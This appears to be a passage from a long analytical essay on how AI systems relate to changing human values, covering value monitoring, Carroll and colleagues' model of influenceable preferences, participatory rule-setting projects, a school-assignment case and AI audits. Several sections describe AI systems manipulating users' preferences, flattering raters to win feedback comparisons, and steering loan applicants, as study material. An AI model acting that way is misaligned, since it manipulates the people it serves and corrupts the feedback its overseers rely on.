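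In the same year, Van de Poel and Olya Kudina offered a different answer. Drawing on the American pragmatist John Dewey, they treat values as tools for evaluating situations. People carry these tools over from earlier experience and partly share them with others. When a technology creates a kind of situation that the old tools do not fit, people first feel that something is wrong without being able to say what. They then inquire into the situation, try out an interpretation, and see whether it resolves the trouble. If similar inquiries elsewhere produce the same result, the shared value changes.

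Van de Poel and Kudina use the example of Google Glass, glasses with a camera that Google introduced in 2013. Google promised wearers control over their own data, which fitted the usual idea of privacy. People nearby were still uneasy, partly because they could not tell when the device was recording. They worked out other ideas of privacy, including an expectation that strangers in public will politely ignore one another. Van de Poel and Kudina call the change "value dynamism" if such an idea stays with one device, "value adaptation" if people apply it more widely, and "value emergence" if no existing value was of any help.

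A realist can reply that privacy always included being left alone at dinner, and that Google Glass only made people notice. The history can't settle this disagreement, because both sides describe the same events. The pragmatist account better explains why changes cluster around new technologies, while the realist account makes it easier to say that a society has changed for the worse.

The two accounts give the same advice for most design decisions, because under either one a system built on today's best understanding may be unacceptable later. They differ when the bank learns that its customers' values have changed and has to decide whether to follow. For a realist, the change may be moral regress, and then following it would be a mistake. Van de Poel and Kudina can answer that a new value must actually resolve the problem, and whether it does depends largely on the outside world, not only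 on how people feel. But on their account, an inquiry starts only when people feel uneasy. If an AI system soothed people's unease about surveillance, they might never begin an inquiry, and the surveillance would continue.

### Detecting changes in values

Van der Weij and colleagues recommend watching for value change throughout a technology's life. One tool for this is ValueMonitor, software that traces values in texts about a technology at frequent intervals, even when the writers do not name them. For example, a customer may write that the bank turned her down and nobody could tell her why, which is a complaint about a lack of explainability even though she never uses the word. Tristan de Wildt, one of the Delft researchers, develops text-mining tools, including probabilistic topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur together.

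Text is cheap to collect and quickly reflects new controversies, but it over-represents people who write. Someone refused a loan is less likely to publish an article about lending than a banker or an academic. How often a value is mentioned is also an uncertain guide to its importance, since people write a lot about values under threat and little about those they take for granted. If language models produce more and more of the text, an analyst may end up measuring patterns in the models' output instead of people's values.

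Surveys such as the World Values Survey and the European Values Study reach people who never publish anything. They repeat the same questions so that researchers can compare one year with another, but fixed questions are poor at detecting new values. Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of values is probably the most influential in psychology, holds that the same ten basic values exist everywhere and that only their relative importance can change. A questionnaire limited to those ten would record a demand for explainable AI, if at all, as a small change in their relative importance.

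Surveys of personal values can also miss the values that govern what people do together. Van de Poel cites the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri on "pluralistic ignorance", in which people privately reject a norm but follow it because each believes the others support it. In Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, surveys find low support for female genital cutting, yet the practice is widespread. In Yemen, by contrast, support is higher than prevalence, at 41 per cent compared with 22.6 per cent. Researchers therefore have to ask people both what they approve of and what they think others approve of.

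The timing of a survey can cause further errors. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, health and safety gained importance relative to privacy, democracy and economic welfare, and part of that change later reversed. A survey in the first months could have suggested a lasting shift, and one that skipped the pandemic could have missed the change. Interviewing the same adults repeatedly can also miss changes between generations. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people form their values mainly before adulthood, so societies change mostly as one generation replaces another. If he is right, a panel of the same customers could report stable values for twenty years while the values of the bank's customers as a whole changed.

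### Systems that influence what they are meant to satisfy

Surveys and text analysis can show that values have changed, but not why. Philosophers of technology increasingly hold that technologies and values shape each other. In 2016, internet trolls shaped Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay by teaching it racist and antisemitic language, and the company shut it down within a day. A system's influence on its users is harder to see, and it creates a problem for any developer who wants a system to give people what they want.

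Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their opening example, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to order fast food. If the assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, its best course may be to calm her worries about her health. She would end up content, but the Alice who made the first request might be horrified.

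Engineers usually model such a task with a single reward function R(s, a, s′), which scores the step from state s to state s′ when the system takes action a. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates an action. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), and the probability of what happens next becomes

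T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The system's action therefore helps determine the person's next cognitive state θ′, and with it the standard by which the person will judge later actions. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no way of behaving is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes the material at first and scores being shown it at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at 100. If doing nothing scores 0 with the original Bob, three rounds give these totals.

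| Whose preferences count | Show conspiracies three times | Do nothing three times | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −300 | 0 | Nothing |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | Shows conspiracies |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | 0 | Shows conspiracies |

When a system is scored at each moment by Bob's current preferences, it gives him one bad round to make him easier to please afterwards. Scoring this way seems natural, since Bob is the one living through each moment, and recommender systems trained on clicks over a long period are scored in roughly this way.

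Later preferences have a different appeal, because people often understand an experience better afterwards. However, judging everything by the final Bob's preferences removes even the first round's penalty, so the system would manipulate him even if it had only one round. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles the usual training of chatbots on human feedback, in which people compare answers after reading them. An answer that flatters the reader or hides its weaknesses can win the comparison. The sycophantic GPT-4o update fits this description, but θ includes moods and beliefs as well as values, so flattery can raise a rating without changing anyone's values.

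Bob's earlier preferences look like the safe choice in the table only because he starts out disliking conspiracies. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, the system will keep him one. If he later drifts back to his old self, the system will influence him again, against his current wishes. Collecting his preferences again every year may not help, since by then he will probably ask for more of the same.

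A system that serves someone's earlier preferences can even make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he later scores each round of that life at −10.

Changing how far ahead the system plans does not solve the problem either. A system that evaluates each moment by Bob's current preferences gains nothing by showing him conspiracies if it plans over two rounds or fewer. But a system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets attention now but reduces trust later. Planning further ahead would take that loss of trust into account.

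Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The most cautious allows the system to act only if the person, in every cognitive state they could reach, would rate the result at least as highly as that of doing nothing. This protects Bob, but in his case it permits only inaction. Under the same rule, a tutor could hardly teach a pupil who hates the first lesson and comes to love the subject. The numbers for that pupil could be the same as Bob's, so the mathematics cannot distinguish education from manipulation, and someone has to judge which influences are legitimate.

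These examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often real systems fail this way. Carroll and colleagues describe sycophancy and clickbait as consistent with their analysis, which is weaker than showing that influence on preferences caused either. They also assume that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning. For the bank's chat assistant, it might mean an appointment with a loan officer, a visit to another lender or no loan at all. But the difficulty remains even though they assume the designer fully knows what Bob wants and how he changes, which no real developer does.

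### What an experiment on AI persuasion could show

Whether this matters in practice depends partly on how well AI systems can influence people, which researchers can test. They might find, for example, that a chatbot changes more minds than champion debaters do and raises three times as much money for charity per conversation as professional canvassers.

The donations would be the more telling result, because donors have to give up money rather than just agree with a chatbot. But a ratio does not show how large an effect is. Three times as much could mean $3 per conversation instead of $1, or $60 instead of $20. Comparing AI with skilled people also measures only relative skill, and even a champion debater may not change many minds.

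An appeal can persuade someone to give money without causing a lasting change in their values. Suppose a chatbot persuades a woman to give $20 to a charity that provides clean water. She may have always cared about strangers and only learned that the charity is effective, which would change one of her beliefs but not her values. Schwartz defines values as applying across situations, so researchers would need evidence beyond the donation to show that hers had changed. They could check months later whether she gives more weight to strangers' interests when she votes or chooses a job, compared with similar people who never had the conversation.

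Adults' values can change, but most known causes are bigger than one conversation. Van de Poel cites studies that found changes after migration, education, terrorist attacks and the financial crisis. He also mentions a claim that using laptops shifted the values of children in Ethiopia towards greater gender equality. Years of daily conversation with an assistant may be more like these experiences than a canvasser's visit, so experiments with short conversations could understate the long-term effect. They could also overstate it if people soon forget what they heard or other influences pull them back.

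AI could change a society's values without changing anyone's private ones. If a norm persists because people misjudge what others privately think (pluralistic ignorance), their beliefs about their neighbours matter as much as their own convictions. A chatbot might weaken the norm against a practice by telling each resident that most others no longer object to it, even if every resident still objected. Researchers who measured only each person's own opinion would find no effect.

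Persuasion can also do harm without changing anyone's values. The bank's assistant could talk an applicant into a loan too large for her by making the repayments sound easy. She would be less secure, even though she valued security as much as before.

### Designing for values that may change

Van der Weij and colleagues recommend three design strategies, mainly for changes that come from outside the technology.

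Adaptability means that people can alter the system itself. The bank could keep its cut-offs and review rules separate from the model, so that it can adopt a new definition of fairness without building a new model. But whoever can change the settings can also change them for the worse, and an agent that adapts by itself may lose a value that its designers built into it.

Flexibility in use means people can use the same product in different ways. Van der Weij and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that residents can adjust by hand. In the bank, applicants could ask for a person instead of the assistant, and officers could use the score to choose which applications to read first, but not to decide the result. This works only if officers have enough time to read the applications.

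Value robustness means choosing a design that remains good enough if people come to rank, understand or specify values differently. Designers list several plausible sets of values and look for the option with the best average score across them. In an invented example, a bank scores two designs from 0 to 10. A complex model that analyses every bank transaction gets 9 for access to credit, 3 for privacy and 4 for explainability. A simpler model gets 6, 7 and 7.

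| Weights for access, privacy and explainability | Complex model | Simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Today: 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | **7.3** | 6.3 |
| Privacy comes first: 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 5.0 | **6.7** |
| Explanation comes first: 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 5.3 | **6.7** |
| Average | 5.9 | **6.6** |

The complex model is best under today's weights but not on average across the three futures. That average treats the futures as equally likely. If the bank thinks today's weights are more than about 61 per cent likely to last, and splits the remaining probability equally among the others, the complex model is best again. The choice of model therefore depends heavily on who draws up the list of futures, which is a question for public participation.

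Choosing a design that is good enough in every future can also give a different result from choosing the one with the best average. A third model with 10 for access, 10 for privacy and 0 for explainability would average 7.3, more than either of the others. But it would score only 5 if explanation came first, and it could never give an applicant a reason. If the bank requires at least 6 in every future, only the simple model passes. Requiring a minimum seems the better rule where a bad result would be hard to reverse.

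Value robustness protects only against changes that somebody has thought of. It would not have helped a bank that chose its model before anyone listed explainability as a value. Adaptability is more useful in such cases, as long as the bank can still afford to change the system. The two can also conflict. Van der Weij and colleagues warn that designers may make a product technically robust, so that it works under many conditions, by making it less adaptable.

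Updating an AI system's rules to match people's values can compound the system's influence on those values. Suppose a bank's AI assistant steers applicants towards larger loans, they grow used to debt, and the bank then relaxes its lending rules because customers now care less about caution. Each adjustment follows the customers' current values but gives the assistant more room to influence them. The bank could check for this by sending a random group of applicants to loan officers instead and comparing what the two groups say they want a year later. The comparison would miss any influence that spreads when people who use the assistant talk to people who don't.

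## Public participation in setting and revising values

A bank that wants its lending model to cope with several possible futures needs someone to list those futures and judge how likely each one is. Its managers could do that alone, but their guesses would affect applicants and residents. Participation would give those people a say. It can range from an online survey to a binding vote, so it helps to ask of every project whom the organisers recruit, what they ask, how they combine the answers, who turns the result into rules, and who can reopen it. Care at one step does not make up for a mistake at another, so even a fair vote is of little use if the people most affected could not take part.

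### Three projects

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, arranges for volunteers to drive surplus food from shops and caterers to shelters and food pantries. In 2018 its dispatchers picked a recipient for each donation by hand, often for convenience, and 20 per cent of the recipient organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year's work with the people involved to build an algorithm that recommends recipients. The software modelled each participant's judgement separately, and these models voted on the participants' behalf.

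In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited the public to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic already trained its Claude models with Constitutional AI, a method that teaches a language model to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) compares a model trained on the public's constitution with one trained on Anthropic's own.

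OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. When it released a new version in February 2025, it was already running pilot studies with around 1,000 people (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes OpenAI's first attempt to turn public input into changes to the document.

### Who takes part

412 Food Rescue emailed its contacts, and the researchers limited each group to between five and eight people. All the staff who oversaw matching also joined. All but one of the 23 participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a survey had at least a bachelor's degree. The people who eat the food did not take part. The organisation had no contact details for them, and earlier interviews suggested that they knew little about how the food reached them, so the staff of pantries and shelters spoke for them. Having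 staff speak for them is defensible when the question is how far a volunteer should drive, but harder to defend when it is who needs food most.

The chatbot project surveyed a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The survey company's tools did not let the researchers match for race. The researchers screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because a trial without that filter had produced poor data. OpenAI's roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all the participants could read English.

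The right sample depends on its purpose, though critics can fairly call all three of these samples unrepresentative. A random sample of 1,000 people can show what the public at large would accept, but it will include only about ten people from a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population. If a chatbot harms that group most, ten people are unlikely to shape the result, and the organisers would do better to deliberately recruit many more of them. For the food service, a national sample would have made no sense, and a small group let the researchers examine each person's reasoning closely. Lee and colleagues planned to recruit minority participants and the pantries' clients in their next round.

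Another complaint is that participants do unpaid or badly paid work for somebody else's product. Lee and colleagues offered $10 an hour for up to five individual sessions and a workshop, and eight of the 23 participants dropped out when their jobs or schedules changed. The workers who rated Huang and colleagues' finished models earned at least $15.50 an hour. A simple response is to pay more, which would probably bring in people who cannot afford to volunteer but would give them no say in what happens to their work afterwards.

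Some people deliberately stay away, and *Power to the People?* (2022), a study of participatory AI projects, points out that abstaining can itself be a form of participation. An organiser who treats every absence as indifference will miss those who object to the whole project, and surveys about how a system should behave rarely let people say that it shouldn't be built.

### What the organisers ask

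In the food project, each participant saw pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get a donation. The pairs differed in travel time, local poverty, the number of people served and a few other factors. The software assumed that a person's liking for a match x is a weighted sum of its features,

μ(x) = βᵀx

plus some random noise, and it estimated the weights β from 40 to 50 choices. In a later session participants wrote their own scoring rules. They then compared the two models and picked the one that represented them better. Of the 15 who got that far, Lee and colleagues report, ten picked the model that had learned from their choices and five picked the rules they had written.

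The same person could express different values under the two methods. One member of staff gave priority to income and poverty when she wrote rules. When she compared pairs, she thought of her daily work and gave more weight to travel time. She chose the model based on her comparisons because she thought the factors it favoured mattered most in practice, although the model based on her rules appealed to her as a way of pushing herself. A volunteer found that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing her rules that size should not matter. The questions helped both women form opinions they had not settled beforehand.

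Huang and colleagues asked people to agree or disagree with short statements about how a chatbot should behave. They used Polis, an online tool that also lets participants write statements for one another to vote on. The researchers started the discussion with 21 examples, and participants had to vote at least 30 times before adding their own. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They also removed a demand that the AI report illegal activity, because no change to a constitution could have given the model the means to do it. This removal accurately reflected what the experiment could deliver, but it also limited public input to the part of the system that the researchers were ready to change.

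Participants in OpenAI's exercise each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts chosen by the company, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. They did not read the Model Spec. Ranking answers is easier than judging an abstract rule, but people who look at one answer at a time cannot easily weigh what would happen if the model gave the same kind of answer to everyone. For example, someone may be comfortable with a chatbot writing one persuasive political message but strongly object to it writing a million, each tailored to its reader.

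### How the answers are combined

WeBuildAI used the Borda count, in which each voter ranks m options and the option in position k gets m − k points. With three options, the points are 2, 1 and 0.

Suppose the bank asks 100 residents to rank three lending rules, A, B and C. Sixty rank A first, B second and C last, and forty rank B first, C second and A last. The bank then opens a branch in the next town, where 30 people rank A first, C second and B last.

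| Rule | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total | Points from the 30 newcomers | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 | 60 | **180** |
| B | 60 | 80 | **140** | 0 | 140 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 70 |

Although 60 of the 100 residents like A best, B wins the first count by 140 points to 120 because nobody puts B last. With the newcomers, A wins by 180 to 140. Eleven newcomers would have been enough to change the result. The departure of eleven of the forty residents who like B best would also have been enough, leaving B with 118 points and A with 120. If the bank drops C from the list because it is found to be illegal, A beats B by 60 to 40, even though hardly anyone wanted C. Nobody has changed their mind in any of these cases. The bank therefore has to recount when people join or leave, and whoever decides on the options has some power over the winner.

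WeBuildAI makes it easy to recount the votes because the software already holds everyone's model, but people still have to decide how much each model counts. Nearly all the participants thought that some groups should have more influence than others. On average they gave 46 per cent of the votes to the organisation's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Only three members of staff took part, so each had about eight times as much voting weight as a donor. The participants favoured the staff because they know the whole operation, which is a sensible reason. But one volunteer was dismayed that the staff gave less weight than she did to poverty and access to food. She called the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to make it, but she trusted the organisation less than before.

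Huang and colleagues protected minorities in another way. Their software sorted voters into two groups according to how they had voted, and scored each statement by its group-aware consensus,

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s)

Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. If 98 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one accept a statement, it has the support of about 89 per cent of all voters but scores only 0.69. A second statement, which 86 per cent of each group accept, scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second, less popular statement would get in. The researchers chose that cut-off to get as many separate ideas as Anthropic's constitution had, which was 95, and did not derive it from any theory of consent.

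*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring answers part of this objection, because a dissenting group can block a statement that a simple majority supports. But a minority still needs most other people to agree before a statement of its own is adopted. The method also protects only the groups that show up in the voting patterns, and people with disabilities, for instance, may be spread across both groups. They had wide support in this case anyway, and the public's constitution calls for answers that are accessible to them, which Anthropic's did not specifically do.

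### Who turns the answers into rules

In the food project, the participants' models produced the ranking directly. A dispatcher would see the top twelve recipients, with the reasons for each and the average ranking from every group, and make the final choice. Almost all participants approved of this because a dispatcher may know things the algorithm does not, such as which shelter makes peach pies.

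The chatbot's constitution needed more editing. Researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Several people did the merging independently and then settled their differences, which limits any one editor's influence. More importantly, nobody asked the public what the model should do when two principles conflict, and Huang and colleagues left that to the model. This brings back the earlier problem of incomplete specifications, because people who disagree about honesty and kindness mostly disagree about cases where an answer cannot be both.

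OpenAI's process had more stages between the participants and the rules. The company had a reasoning model read the Model Spec and rank the same four answers that participants had ranked. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a separate automated process then drafted changes to resolve the disagreements, and internal reviewers decided which to accept.

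The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the participants agreed with one another. The ranker had also learned from human preference data before it was given the Spec, so it might have matched people fairly well whatever the Spec contained. OpenAI acknowledges that this earlier training probably affected how the ranker interpreted the rules.

OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes for the next version of the Spec, deferred others and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news item, reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content. That report supports few conclusions, because OpenAI itself names targeted political persuasion as a risk that the study could not capture, and calls for more deliberation before more consequential changes. The company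 also said that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority in the Spec. It did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether participants would have recognised the proposals as their own.

People who call participation consultation without power usually object to this. OpenAI has a reasonable defence. Its reviewers have to consider mass manipulation and whether a model can judge a user's intent, and somebody who has ranked twenty sets of answers has not had the chance to consider either. A company responsible for harm can hardly promise to do whatever a survey recommends. This defence justifies a right to refuse, with reasons, but it does not justify failing to go back and ask participants about the wording.

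Organisers can give the public more control in a narrower setting. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a method for dividing a public budget. A committee of citizens defined the kinds of impact that projects should have, and an online vote set how much money would follow individual votes and how much would go to each kind of impact. These choices became parameters of the algorithm and affected which projects got money. Letting citizens decide is much easier here than it would be for the safety rules of a chatbot with users worldwide, because the stakes were limited and the budget was fixed.

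### Who can reopen the result

In all three projects the organisers decided when participation started and stopped. An obvious criticism is that a one-off exercise fixes the views of one group at one time, while the values, the users and the system keep changing. OpenAI did continue to involve the public to some extent. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) still lists collective alignment among the company's investments and says that many changes since the first version came from public feedback. It also says that anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, which a broad group from across the company approves. Outsiders can criticise a rule, but they cannot vote on it or make the company reconsider it.

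*The Right to AI* (2025), which argues for wide public involvement in AI, warns that repeated consultations without tangible results may cause "participation fatigue". Organisers can ask less often and tell people what came of their last answers. They can also follow WeBuildAI's design, in which a model votes for each participant, so she doesn't have to consider over a hundred donations on a busy day. But the model may keep voting after she has changed her mind or left the organisation. A sensible rule would let each model expire after a year or two unless its owner confirms it. Lee and colleagues considered letting people join at any time and update their models, which would help as long as people returned to do so.

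*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) considers the idea for AI systems that combine models from many contributors. Each model could rank the options in a decision, and the Borda rule could combine the rankings. The researchers say they have laid only a technical foundation, since they assembled and ran the test systems themselves. They add that such a system could weight votes by contribution. This would give the most influence to those with the money and skill to build good models, and none to people who are affected by the system but contribute no model, though it may seem fair to contributors.

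### Dissent and the channels that carry it

Dissent often concerns questions that organisers did not put to participants. Dobbe and colleagues take their idea of dissent from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that it is the form of feedback particular to modern democracies. Citizens who protest against a law tell its makers that it is faulty and should be amended or abandoned. Dobbe and colleagues define dissent in AI as purposive feedback that lies outside the range of earlier inputs and challenges the grounds on which people had agreed about a system.

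The definition matters because learning systems handle unusual feedback badly. Suppose 10,000 people rate the bank's chat assistant, and ten of them write that the bank should not be looking at their rent payments. Their ratings are a tenth of one per cent of the total and will hardly move the average. But these ten people are dissenting about whether the bank should collect the data at all, and averaging satisfaction scores cannot settle that question. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position when they had doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

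Dissent gives the bank a reason to review a rule, but the bank still has to judge each objection on its merits, because some should be rejected. A resident of the richer district, for example, may object to fair lending because he dislikes his poorer neighbours.

People also need ways to object after a consultation has closed. They can file a complaint to report that something is wrong, or appeal to ask for a different decision in their own case. A permanent panel, such as Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents the city's benefit recipients, can question the rule behind many cases. Users sometimes carry out a kind of audit by testing a system themselves and publishing what they find.

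These channels work poorly if nobody connects them. Suppose 200 applicants on short contracts appeal against a refusal, and loan officers grant every appeal. The model will go on refusing people like them, and those who do not know they can appeal will get nothing. The bank should therefore count appeals by reason and commit to reviewing the rule when similar appeals reach a set number, say twenty in a quarter. Someone outside the lending department should keep the count, since that department has the most to lose from a review.

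People also need to be able to find the channels. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) reports workshops on Avola, an algorithmic system listed in a public register of algorithms. Six participants mapped who controls the system and who can send feedback to whom. They added missing people and organisations and marked parts that the register did not explain. The staff of civil society groups asked about the complaints channels in particular. If people who work on digital rights have to ask about these channels, an ordinary citizen with a grievance will probably struggle to find them too.

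### Agreed values that failed in San Francisco

In 2011 San Francisco's school district began using an algorithm to assign students to schools, hoping to reduce racial isolation, give all children access to the same opportunities and make the process transparent. Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) found in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* that parents largely shared the district's values. The Board of Education nevertheless voted in December 2018 to abandon the algorithm and design a new system, because segregation had increased and parents were unhappy.

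Families ranked as many schools as they liked. The district gave priority to brothers and sisters of current pupils, and then to children from the areas where schools had the lowest test scores. The algorithm was a variant of a method called top trading cycles, which in its basic form works like this:

1. Each child points to her favourite school that still has a place, and each school points to the child with the highest priority there.
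2. Following the arrows always leads to at least one closed loop. Every child in a loop gets the school she points to.
3. Those children and places drop out, and the rest repeat the process.

If Ana and Ben each have priority at the school the other prefers, they swap. No family can gain by lying about its preferences, and no child could get a better place without another getting a worse one.

On its own terms the system worked well for the children it was meant to help, as the applications for kindergarten in 2017 show.

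| | Children with area priority | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Got their first choice | 96% | 58% |
| Average number of schools ranked | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| Third-graders meeting the English standard at the school they joined | 45.0% | 57.2% |

The priority looks like a success in the first row and a failure in the last. Children with priority joined better-scoring schools than the average one in their own neighbourhoods, where 31.6 per cent of third-graders met the standard, but they remained well behind the rest. The algorithm satisfied the preferences that families submitted, which were a proxy for what the district wanted. One mother of a child with special needs had no car, and a counsellor suggested a school three blocks uphill. A family in her position may rank a weaker school first because it is close, and the district then counts the child's admission as a success. Black parents had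 also told the district that their children faced racism in mixed classrooms, so some families may have had good reasons to avoid the schools with the highest scores.

Transparency failed in much the same way. The algorithm followed exact rules that anyone could in principle explain, but none of the 13 parents Robertson and colleagues interviewed felt they clearly understood it. Parents generally called it "the lottery", though chance only broke ties. Some shared strategies for beating it that, in theory, could not help.

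Parents who disliked their result could enter further rounds, but some got the same answer again without explanation. On Reddit, parents advised one another to keep going back to the enrolment office in person, or to stay on a waiting list until ten days into the school year. An appeal process like that mostly serves people with free time. If the district had relied on complaints to find problems, it would also have learned mainly about those of better-off families.

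Robertson and colleagues did not test how much of the rise in segregation the algorithm caused, and other factors, such as changes in where families live, can also increase segregation. They also acknowledge that they interviewed few poor families and few Black or Hispanic ones. Some families may have listed few schools because they had priority and expected to get their first choice. Still, the case casts doubt on whether a better consultation about values in 2011 would have helped much, because parents would probably have endorsed the same values. Asking poorer parents to try out the application, including the journey to school, would have been more useful.

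### Whether participation changes anything

Lee and colleagues tested their algorithm on 1,760 real donations from 2018. The half of recipient organisations that received the least got about 5 per cent of donations when dispatchers allocated them, and would have got about 20 per cent under the algorithm. The Gini index, a measure of inequality from 0 to 100, would have fallen from 68 to 42. More food would have gone to poorer areas, and the typical trip would have been slightly shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15.

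These are large gains, but they came from a replay of old records in which no recipient could turn down a donation and no volunteer could refuse to drive. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from participation. Dispatchers tended to pick organisations they remembered, and any program that considers all eligible recipients would avoid that. Choosing at random gave an even lower Gini index, 32. A fairer test would compare the collective algorithm with one that used only the three staff members' models. If the results were nearly the same, the other participants would have made the process more legitimate without much changing where the food went.

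The chatbot experiment had a better comparison, since Huang and colleagues trained both models in the same way apart from the constitution. On a standard test of social stereotypes, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories, and disability was among those that improved most. The two models did equally well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other declined to answer. Human raters' scores for helpfulness did not differ significantly between the models. The difference in their scores for harm was barely significant, but the paper calls that score "harmlessness" in its text and "harmfulness" in a table, so it is hard to tell which model did better.

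The public's model matched the political opinions of Americans slightly less well than the other model did, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model more often declined to give political opinions. The public had asked for impartiality, and a model that copied the public's opinions would not have been impartial.

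That fits the idea that the constitution made the difference, but it doesn't prove that the model follows the constitution. Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly, and *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing constitutions for AI, notes that researchers had yet to investigate how far a model follows any particular principle. The public's constitution was also worded more positively than Anthropic's, with more about what to do and less about what to avoid. A few employees writing in that style might have achieved a similar reduction in bias. The experiment is stronger evidence that a constitution written by the public does no obvious damage to a model's abilities than that public involvement makes models fairer.

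OpenAI changed some of the written rules in its Model Spec after consulting 1,000 people in 2025, but it is unknown whether users saw different behaviour as a result. In its 2026 account, the company concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can lag behind new versions.

Participation may be as useful for what organisers learn from it as for the votes it produces. Staff in the food project discovered that they had been applying different standards, with some preferring medium-sized organisations and others large ones. They had also assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but the volunteers' models showed that many did not. One staff member suspected that she had got this impression from the volunteers who complained. All the participants said that the organisation's openness to different groups made them trust it and the algorithm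 more, although people who stay for a year of interviews are likely to be well disposed already.

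## Audits and what they can establish

Consulting residents can help a bank decide what fair lending means, and an audit can check whether the bank lends that way. This kind of audit began with government economists who wanted to detect racial discrimination in housing (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024, *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*).

### What auditors examine, and who they are

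What an audit can find depends on what the auditor examines.

| Object of the audit | What an auditor of the bank would do | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Check how old the loan records are and whether both districts appear in them | A model that treats one district badly despite good data |
| Model | Send it pairs of applications that differ only in the district | Officers who overrule it more often for one district |
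| Organisation | Read the bank's policies and ask staff how they follow them | A poor model in a well-run bank |
| Whole decision process | Follow people from their first enquiry to a loan, a refusal or an appeal | Faults inside any one step, which gets less attention |

Auditors also differ in their ties to the developer. Hartmann and colleagues distinguish internal auditors, who work for the developer, from hired auditors, who have a contract with it, and independent auditors, who have no contract with it. Independent auditors include regulators, researchers, journalists, campaigners and ordinary users. ProPublica's reporters, for example, were independent auditors when they examined the COMPAS risk scores.

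Internal auditors usually see the most because they can examine training data and unfinished versions of a model, which companies often protect as trade secrets. Outsiders may only be able to send inputs and read the outputs. But Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?* that companies rarely share the results of internal audits and that the public does not find them credible. They also stress that any audit depends on records. For example, if a bank does not log which version of its model scored each applicant, even a skilled auditor with the bank's cooperation may be unable to explain last year's refusals.

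### An internal audit, stage by stage

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by Google employees, sets out the best-known procedure for internal audits. The audit takes place before release and has five stages. The paper illustrates it with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients, one that wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse and one that wants photo booths to take a picture when the customer smiles.

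1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the product is for and which principles it has to meet, and hardly touch the system itself. They write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its social impact. The worst outcome for the photo booth seems to be an annoyed customer. For the screening tool, it is a child's death or the needless separation of a family.
2. **Mapping.** The auditors record who is responsible for each part and interview the people who built it, because decisions that each made sense locally can combine badly. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a standard method in aerospace engineering for listing the ways a design could fail. One possible failure of the booth is that it excludes autistic people, or people whose culture treats photographs as formal occasions, because they smile differently or not at all.
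3. **Artifact collection.** The auditors gather the documents that the product team should have written, and may make the team write any that are missing. These include a model card, which states what a model is for and how well it works for different groups, and a datasheet, which explains where the data came from. The booth's datasheet shows that about 78 per cent of the people in its training photographs are 45 or younger.
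4. **Testing.** The auditors try to cause the failures on their list. For the screening tool, they would submit profiles of many different families to see whether the model links risk to race or poverty. They then grade each risk by its likelihood and severity.
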